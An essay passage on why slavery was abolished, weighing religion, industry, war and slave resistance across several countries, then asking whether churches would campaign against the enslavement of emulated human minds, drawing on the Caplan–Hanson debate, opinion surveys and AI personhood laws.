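When Parliament debated emancipation in 1833, members with industrial interests were more likely to vote for a shorter apprenticeship and less compensation for owners. They had little to lose, since only one manufacturer in the Commons had links to slave ownership, compared with 30 percent of the merchants. But financial interest does not fully explain the votes, because only 7 percent of titled members had such links and they were, if anything, less favourable to abolition than others. In their speeches on all subjects, industrialists talked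 more about harm and fairness and less about loyalty and authority. Textile manufacturers could vote much like other industrialists without threatening most of their cotton supply, because it came from slaveholders in the United States, where the British law did not apply.

Religion does not explain the industrialists' votes in this study, but the study's measure of religion is narrow. Figueroa and Fouka counted members as Dissenters only if they were Quakers or Unitarians, so the measure does not distinguish evangelical Anglicans from other Anglicans. Chapels also grew quickly in industrial towns, so it is hard to tell from the parish figures alone whether factories or chapels led to the petitions. The safest reading is that industry gave money and influence to people who already had reasons to dislike slavery, which many of them had learned in chapel.

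The historian Edward Rugemer makes a similar distinction for the United States. In a review quoted in Harvey's *Religion, Morality, and History*, he complains that John Ashworth's long class-based account of American antislavery leaves out religion, which is "like writing maritime history without reference to the sea". Rugemer accepts that a wish to defend wage labour may have made antislavery more popular, but denies that it produced the movement.

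### Revivals and antislavery societies

Religious revivals reached some American counties much more than others, so researchers can test whether they increased support for antislavery politics. Hammond (1974), in *Revival religion and antislavery politics*, found that counties with more revivals later gave more votes to antislavery parties, even after he accounted for other differences between them. But votes are an imperfect measure of opposition to slavery, because voting was only partly secret and required little sacrifice, and antislavery parties also attracted people who mainly wanted to keep western land for white farmers.

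In *The Power of Religious Activism in Tocqueville's America*, Masters and Young (2022) used Hammond's counts of revivals to study the founding of local antislavery societies in 55 New York counties between 1835 and 1838, when mobs often attacked abolitionist meetings. The share of counties with at least one society rose from 36 to 84 percent over that period. In their model, an otherwise average county had a 74 percent chance of forming its first society in 1835 if it had many revivals and much missionary work, compared with 5 percent if it had little of either.

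After adjusting for population, newspapers, post offices, voting and industry, counties without a factory ended up with more than twice as many antislavery societies for their population as similar counties with one. This is the opposite of the British pattern, so industry by itself probably did not make people oppose slavery.

Masters and Young's results support their argument that religious excitement mattered, but not their argument that the ordinary clergy did not. A county with 10 percent more Presbyterian and Congregationalist clergy was about 11 percent more likely to form its first antislavery society, and still about 10 percent more likely after controlling for revivals and missions. Settled ministers mattered less for the number of societies that formed later. They may have lent a new and unpopular cause a pulpit or a hall, after which revival converts could spread it themselves.

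These estimates are rough because they cover only 55 counties. Some of the link may also come from settlement patterns, since families from New England brought revival religion and a dislike of slavery to parts of New York. The effect is still large, and it fits the way abolitionists recruited, by asking people to confess and repent. In Britain, *The Cobbs of Margate*, a study of one evangelical family in Kent, also stresses the part that "vital religion" played in moving people to act when they stood to lose by it.

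Southern revivals did not turn people against slavery. They filled churches whose ministers defended it, so revivals seem to have had that effect only where preachers already called slavery a sin and few listeners owned slaves.

### The American war and the slaves' own part

Brown's explanation best accounts for the timing. British writers such as Samuel Johnson mocked American slaveholders for demanding liberty, and Americans replied that British merchants had brought them the slaves. Brown sees these exchanges as evidence of guilty consciences. British Quakers sent Parliament its first petition against the slave trade in 1783, as the war was ending, and the London committee formed four years later. Independence also took the slaveholders of Virginia and the Carolinas out of the empire, which left the Caribbean planters with fewer allies.

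Evangelicals felt the defeat too, but they saw it as a judgment from God. The war therefore complements the religious explanation by showing why religious people who had long tolerated the slave trade stopped doing so in the 1780s. Without Quakers and evangelicals, the same defeat might have led only to more insults. France lost most of its American empire in 1763, and no antislavery movement followed.

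Sinha's case is strongest where enslaved people forced a decision. In the 1770s enslaved people in Massachusetts petitioned the legislature for freedom, and in the early 1780s some won it in court, which soon made slavery unworkable in the state. Drescher notes that leaders of the 1823 Demerara and 1831 Jamaica revolts tried to limit violence and negotiate, which strengthened British abolitionists and hastened emancipation. He also observes that Williams added the chapter on the slaves to *Capitalism and Slavery* late, as a kind of afterword.

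The largest emancipation in the Americas came through war. Abolitionists had campaigned for immediate emancipation for thirty years without freeing the South's four million slaves. During the Civil War, huge numbers of slaves escaped to the Union army, and about 180,000 Black soldiers fought in it. The escapes made it harder for the government to treat slavery as a side issue, and it was harder to send people back to slavery after they had served.

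But many of these people were religious. Quamina was a deacon, Sam Sharpe was a Baptist preacher, and Richard Allen founded a church. Giving enslaved people more of the credit for abolition takes some away from white churches, but not necessarily from religion.

### France, Cuba, Brazil and the Netherlands

In February 1794 the French National Convention abolished slavery in all French colonies, though no religious campaign had asked it to. Over the previous months, radicals had closed churches across France and turned Notre-Dame in Paris into a Temple of Reason. Hundreds of thousands of slaves had been in revolt since 1791 in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, and French officials there freed them in 1793 because they needed soldiers against Spain and Britain. The Convention's decree extended to the other colonies the freedom that slaves in Saint-Domingue had largely won for themselves.

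Religion was therefore not needed to abolish slavery by law. The French case also shows that abolition can be easily reversed without wide public support. Napoleon reversed the decree in 1802, soon after he restored the Catholic Church, and met no mass protest in France. He wanted the revenue from sugar, so his treaty with the pope was probably not the reason. His troops lost in Saint-Domingue, where the former slaves had an army. France abolished slavery for good in 1848, after another revolution.

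Slavery lasted until 1886 in Cuba and 1888 in Brazil, both Catholic. Joaquim Nabuco, a leader of Brazil's abolitionists, complained in 1883 that his movement owed nothing to the Church. The movement grew anyway, mostly in cities, and in its last years slaves walked off the plantations in large numbers. Figueroa and Fouka cite a study of Brazilian elections which found that support for emancipation depended on how much a district relied on slaves rather than immigrants for labour. That is close to what Williams would have predicted, so economic interest may explain more in Brazil than in Britain.

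British Dissenters still had some influence in Cuba and Brazil, which stopped importing slaves under pressure from the British navy. For a time, the navy used more than 14 percent of its fleet against the trade. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that the patrols took about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people. It concludes that the patrols reduced the trade only modestly until Brazil passed its own law against the trade in 1850.

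Most explanations of abolition have trouble with the Netherlands. It was mainly Protestant and had been one of the most commercial countries in the world for two centuries, so Anstey's, Davis's and Haskell's explanations all imply that an antislavery movement should have arisen there early and been popular. There was hardly any movement, and the Dutch kept slaves in Suriname until 1863. Drescher has used this as evidence against theories that derive antislavery from capitalism. It counts equally against the idea that Protestantism leads to abolition even without a particular kind of Protestant to start the campaign. Denmark, also Protestant, decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, but largely because its government expected Britain to do so soon.

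Many devout societies kept slaves for centuries. Ethiopia became a Christian kingdom in the fourth century but did not permanently outlaw slavery until 1942. Catholic, Muslim, Jewish, Buddhist and Hindu authorities all regulated slavery long before any of them opposed it.

### Necessary, sufficient or useful

These comparisons show that religion, even evangelical religion, was not sufficient for abolition. The same evangelical preaching filled both antislavery societies in New York and proslavery churches in Georgia. Religion was not necessary everywhere either, as Saint-Domingue and the Convention showed. People with little faith could also accept arguments against slavery from natural rights and plain humanity, as James Stephen did before his conversion.

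Religion was probably necessary for the British campaign, however, at least for it to succeed as early as 1807 and 1833. Quakers started the campaign and supplied most of its first committee. No other group in Britain had organised against the slave trade by 1783, although many people disliked it. If Quakers and evangelicals had stayed out, manufacturers might eventually have taken up the cause, but nothing in the manufacturers' record suggests they would have started it.

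Religion gave abolition a network, but it also produced a small number of people who would not drop the subject when it was unpopular and who considered the sacrifice irrelevant. Much of the evidence fits the narrower view that churches were only a convenient network for people whom the American war, the new industries or the slave revolts had already made receptive. Clarkson wanted the missionary societies' mailing lists, and chapels were good places to collect signatures. But the same network could have served a cause that required less sacrifice, and London's Quakers had made slave trading a disownable offence in 1761, fourteen years before the American war began. Religious abolitionists still needed a war, a reformed Parliament and several revolts to win. Where such people were missing, as in the Netherlands, commerce and Protestant churches did very little to bring about abolition.

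## Whether religious communities would campaign for emulated minds

British abolitionists appealed to a public that mostly agreed slaves were human beings. Campaigners for emulated minds (ems) might not have that advantage. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks most people would never see ems as human, and he expects a large majority of ems to be slaves in practice.

### Caplan and Hanson on em slavery

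Caplan made this prediction in 2016, in a public quarrel with Robin Hanson over *The Age of Em*. He thinks empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with one another. People feel only mild empathy for animals, so he expects them to feel little for ems, and he expects the law to follow public feeling. Whoever made the first ems could then choose whose brains to copy and how the copies lived, and would have a selfish reason to prefer docile workers.

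Slave owners have usually had trouble finding out how much a worker could do if he tried. Caplan thinks copying emulated minds would solve this problem. An owner could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieved, and then threaten every other copy with pain if it did less. Caplan sees little risk of revolt, because the owners would have selected for obedience. None of this troubles him, because he doubts that emulated minds would be conscious and thinks they would feel no more pain than "paper in a paper-shredder".

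Hanson replied in *The Future of Slavery* that total control is profitable only in certain jobs. Owners could use pain to make people row galleys or pick cotton. But frightened workers do complex work badly and can easily sabotage it, so slaves who did such work usually had more discretion, and some could save money to buy their freedom. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, so he thinks employers would gain little more from enslaving ems than from lending them money and collecting the debt.

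Hanson also argued that slaves have usually been a minority, about 10 percent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) thought this review of the literature was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong. The figure for the South is too low, since slaves made up about a third of the population of the slave states in 1860.

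Hanson's other argument, in *Caplan Debate Status*, is about where the first ems would come from. He points out that early scans would destroy the brain, so either the people scanned would regard ems as human and expect decent treatment, or somebody would have to kill them against their will. But the carpenter fits neither description, because she was already dead when the technicians scanned her. She could have signed the consent form without caring much what happened to the copies. Hanson also admits that attitudes to slavery might change later, and that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive slave could fill a whole industry.

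Caplan complained that Hanson had simply assumed that ems were as human as anyone else, and this is probably their real disagreement. In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan confirms that he thinks sympathy between strangers has a huge influence on society, including on which side the courts favour. If he is right, public sympathy may be almost the only thing that could prevent em slavery, and churches have sometimes been good at producing that sympathy. If Hanson is right, a campaign would be less urgent but easier, since owners would have less to lose. Hanson has the better argument about cruelty, but it does less to rule out an owner who keeps the carpenter's copies as property while giving them interesting work and a small allowance.

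### If the ems are churchgoers

Hanson expects ems to be unusually religious, and expects most of them to be copies of fewer than a thousand people. If one of those people were a Methodist, there could soon be millions of Methodists who remembered the same religious upbringing. By choosing whom to copy, employers would in effect decide which denominations grew.

Enslaved Africans came to English-speaking churches as strangers, but the carpenter's copies would already know the hymns, the minister and her customers in the congregation. Parishioners might therefore find it hard to treat the copies as equipment. They might also find it unbearable to hear her voice a month after her funeral, and decide that the copies were impostors.

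Church membership did not free slaves, and the baptised Virginians who wrote to the bishop of London in 1723 were still enslaved. But membership gave Black Americans places to organise, such as Bethel Church in Philadelphia. Ems would probably need their own churches too, if only because they would think so much faster than humans. Hanson's typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so it would experience some nineteen years between one human Sunday and the next, and six weeks during an hour with a human minister.

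Owners would have the same difficulty. Peter McCluskey, commenting under Caplan's post, calculated that an owner who checked on his workers once a day would see each of them only once every three or four years of the worker's own time. He compared this to supervising sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries, and doubted that slavery would work well that way. Ems could also hold many prayer meetings unobserved between checks.

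But employers would also choose which believers to copy. When Charles Colcock Jones preached to slaves in Georgia against running away, half the congregation walked out. An owner of ems could copy only those who would have stayed. If Caplan is right about docility, religious ems might be especially attached to Paul's advice to slaves, and the churches they formed might never ask for freedom. Human churches could then say that the ems were content, as many southern ministers said of slaves.

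In a church that takes votes, human members could also be alarmed that ems might outvote them. A company could start 200 copies of one Baptist and have them join a congregation of 150. The congregation might respond by giving all copies of one person one vote to share, which would be an odd rule for a church that considered them separate persons.

### What surveys have measured

Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, asked 268 Americans to read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines. The machines replace his brain cells one by one and copy each cell's workings to a computer. His body falls to the ground, and he wakes up inside the computer. Readers then rated how wrong this was on a scale from 1 to 7.

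More religious readers condemned the scientist slightly more. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of religiosity went with 0.18 points more condemnation. Part of this came from concern for purity, the sense that some acts are degrading even if they hurt nobody. When the researchers accounted for purity, the figure fell to 0.11, so the most religious readers would condemn the scientist only about two-thirds of a point more than the least religious. Among 160 visitors to a library in Finland, religiosity made no difference once the researchers had accounted for people's moral attitudes. Condemnation also didn't depend on whether the scientist woke up in a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee.

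Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, gave a similar story to 1,007 people and measured approval instead. People who believed in no afterlife gave the scientist an average of 4.58 out of 7, compared with 4.21 from those who were unsure and 3.91 from believers. All three averages are close to the middle of the scale. About two-thirds of the sample were atheists or agnostics, so the study shows little about regular churchgoers.

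Participants in both studies judged the scientist's decision, not the standing of the resulting emulation. People can condemn the decision and still protect the emulation, just as the Catholic Church condemns in vitro fertilisation (IVF) but protects the children conceived by it. Believers' low scores are therefore weak evidence that they would let a company own the emulation.

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has asked more directly about moral concern. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) covers three surveys of American adults from 2021 and 2023, with 3,500 respondents in all. Of 11 kinds of AI, exact digital copies of human brains received the most moral concern, averaging 3.43 out of 5, ahead of companion robots and video game characters. On sentient AIs in general, 47.9 percent of respondents supported a ban on using the AIs' labour without consent, and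 37.7 percent supported giving them legal rights.

These answers count somewhat against Caplan, who expects people to feel little for ems, but it is easy to be generous to a being that does not exist yet. The first survey, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022), found that about 75 percent of those with an opinion thought sentient AIs deserved respect, but only 48 percent would include them in the "moral circle". Most also thought AIs should be subservient to humans, and many slaveholders could have accepted a similar mix of respect and subservience.

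*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) found that its 1,099 respondents generally opposed mind uploading, but about half agreed that if a language model became able to suffer, people would have to respect its personhood. Being religious was one of the five traits that most consistently predicted attitudes to AI, so churchgoers may not share the average view. A more useful survey would ask churchgoers whether a company may own the carpenter's copies, and how much more they would pay for a staircase if the extra money freed those copies.

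### Present arguments about AI

Religious bodies already argue about whether machines could be persons, but they mean present AI systems, not copies of brains. The evangelical statement of 2019 and Leo XIV's address of October 2026 oppose treating AI as a person. Since Leo's encyclical came out in May, Catholics have also been arguing about consciousness. In section 99, Leo writes that AI systems do not have experiences. He also writes that they lack a moral conscience because they do not judge good and evil.

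Hochschild (2026), in *No, AI Isn’t Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment*, agrees with the pope that present AI is not conscious. But he points out that the encyclical asserts this without arguing for it, and he thinks Catholics can no longer avoid asking what consciousness is. Santa Clara University, a Jesuit university in California, notes that other critics have made a similar complaint, and its ethics centre held a webinar on the question over the summer. In the interview *We Cannot Ensoul Silicon*, the theologian Larry Chapp goes further, arguing that AI will never be conscious.

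This debate could matter for emulated minds, although nobody in it is discussing them. A case against AI based on its lack of experiences or conscience would be much harder to make against a working copy of a brain.

Several American states have legislated on AI personhood. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 barred legal personhood for AI, animals and parts of the natural environment. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and forbidding them to marry or own property. Its definition of AI includes any software that simulates humanlike thinking, so it would cover the carpenter's copies.

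These measures fit what Catholic and evangelical leaders say about current AI, so most of those leaders would have little reason to object. This does not show that churches were behind the laws. Most of Utah's legislators are Latter-day Saints, for example, but the debate there was largely about whether the Great Salt Lake could have rights.

Virginia's assembly ruled out freedom by baptism after Elizabeth Key had won her lawsuit, but Idaho and Utah have passed laws against legal personhood before any emulated mind exists to sue for it. A church in either state could still call emulated minds moral persons, but to campaign for them it would first have to ask for the law's repeal. Churches that are unsure about emulated minds could support a similar bill today and still ask legislators to exempt copies of human brains.

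### Embryos and animals

Churches already lead a campaign against abortion on behalf of beings whose standing is disputed. After the Supreme Court legalised abortion across the United States in 1973, the Catholic bishops planned a network of committees in parishes and congressional districts, a method similar to Clarkson's. The Church also clearly taught that people must treat an embryo as a person from conception, so its campaigners did not have to settle that question first.

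Southern Baptists joined later. In 1971 their Convention asked members to work for laws that would allow abortion after rape or incest, for severe fetal deformity, or to protect the mother's health, including her emotional health. By 1980 the Convention wanted a constitutional amendment against abortion except to save the mother's life. No new biblical evidence had emerged in those nine years, but legal abortion had become common, many evangelicals had come to see it as part of a wider attack on the family, and in 1979 conservatives had begun to win control of the Convention. A change of leaders helped turn a belief into a policy, as it had among the Philadelphia Quakers.

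Churches campaigned for embryos even though embryos cannot ask for help or attend services, which suggests that a strong doctrine can make up for a lack of contact. But most churchgoers have known somebody who was pregnant, and campaigners have relied heavily on ultrasound pictures.

The same churches have done less about embryos in fertility clinics. In February 2024 Alabama's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful death law, and some clinics stopped treating patients. Alabama is one of the most evangelical states in the country, but its legislature protected the clinics from lawsuits in less than three weeks. A Pew survey that spring found that most white evangelicals and most Catholics considered access to IVF a good thing. In June the Southern Baptist Convention criticised the destruction of embryos during IVF but did not call for banning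 the treatment.

An embryo's moral standing does not depend on whether it is in a womb or a freezer. Many churchgoers seem to have judged IVF and abortion differently because couples in their own congregations wanted children. They could fairly answer that IVF aims to create life and abortion to end it. But clinics that discard unused embryos also destroy what these churches consider human beings, and the churches have found this much harder to campaign against than abortion.

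Clergy also helped start the campaign for animals. Arthur Broome helped found an animal protection society in 1824 and later went to prison for its debts. In the 1870s, Cardinal Manning, the archbishop of Westminster, joined the campaign against experiments on living animals. Most churches later left the work to secular groups. The Catholic catechism of 1992 says that making animals suffer or die needlessly is contrary to human dignity, but allows people to use them for food and clothing. Farmers now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, and hardly any church would discipline a member for running a factory farm.

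Doctrine explains part of this, because Christians can believe that animals deserve mercy without believing that they deserve freedom. But it does not explain why churches ask for so little mercy for animals. Most church members eat meat and never meet the animals it comes from. Many more of them know dogs, and the law generally protects dogs better than pigs, although no mainstream theology ranks a dog's soul above a pig's.

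Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, warn that sentient AIs could end up in the position of farmed animals, which people recognise as sentient but do little to protect. This seems a serious danger for emulated minds too. Many churchgoers can oppose abortion without giving up anything on an ordinary day, but opposing the use of emulated minds for labour would mean giving up cheaper goods, much as opposing animal farming means giving up meat. Emulated minds would have an advantage over embryos and pigs because they could argue for themselves.

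### What would move a church to act

Churches have demanded freedom for a being only when their teaching covered it. For others, such as animals, they have asked at most for kindness. The teaching does not have to be certain, since John Paul II's rule for doubtful cases might be enough if a bishop thought emulated minds were probably persons. But teaching is not enough by itself, since the Society that owned the Codrington plantations kept slaves while teaching that they had souls.

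Religious communities are more likely to campaign for a being if they have had contact with it. An enslaved boy's question troubled Warner Mifflin for years, and the death of a missionary whose letters they had read outraged British chapels. An owner of emulated minds could prevent such contact by giving them work that kept them away from the public. Many of the ems Hanson describes would not exist long enough to make friends. People would also have spent years talking to chatbots that could sound hurt or lonely, and ministers would have told them not to take it seriously. A congregation that had learned to dismiss chatbots in this way might ignore the first emulated mind that asked for help.

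If a church's members own emulated minds, the church also needs a way to discipline those members. Quakers have disowned members, though they seldom do so today. The Catholic Church automatically excommunicates people for procuring an abortion, and could in principle do the same for deleting an emulated person. The Southern Baptist Convention can expel a congregation but not an individual. British chapels had little need for discipline in 1833, because few members owned slaves and the campaign targeted Parliament.

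The hardest condition to meet would probably be that members do not profit. Most of Philadelphia's Quaker leaders owned no slaves by the time they turned against slavery, whereas the American Methodists tried to impose their antislavery rule on a church with many slaveholders and soon suspended it. Few churchgoers might own an emulated mind, but many could hold shares, directly or through a pension, in companies that did. Churches could profit too, for example by hiring a copy of a popular preacher to write sermons or a copy of a good accountant to keep the books.

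Timing therefore matters, because a denomination that forbade its members to own emulated minds today, when nobody can buy one, would lose no members and no money. It could also write the rule to cover hiring and shareholding, which the Quakers of Virginia and Maryland needed decades of further rules to work out for slaves. Members might abandon the rule once emulated minds became useful, but they would have to vote openly to repeal it, and some would probably object.
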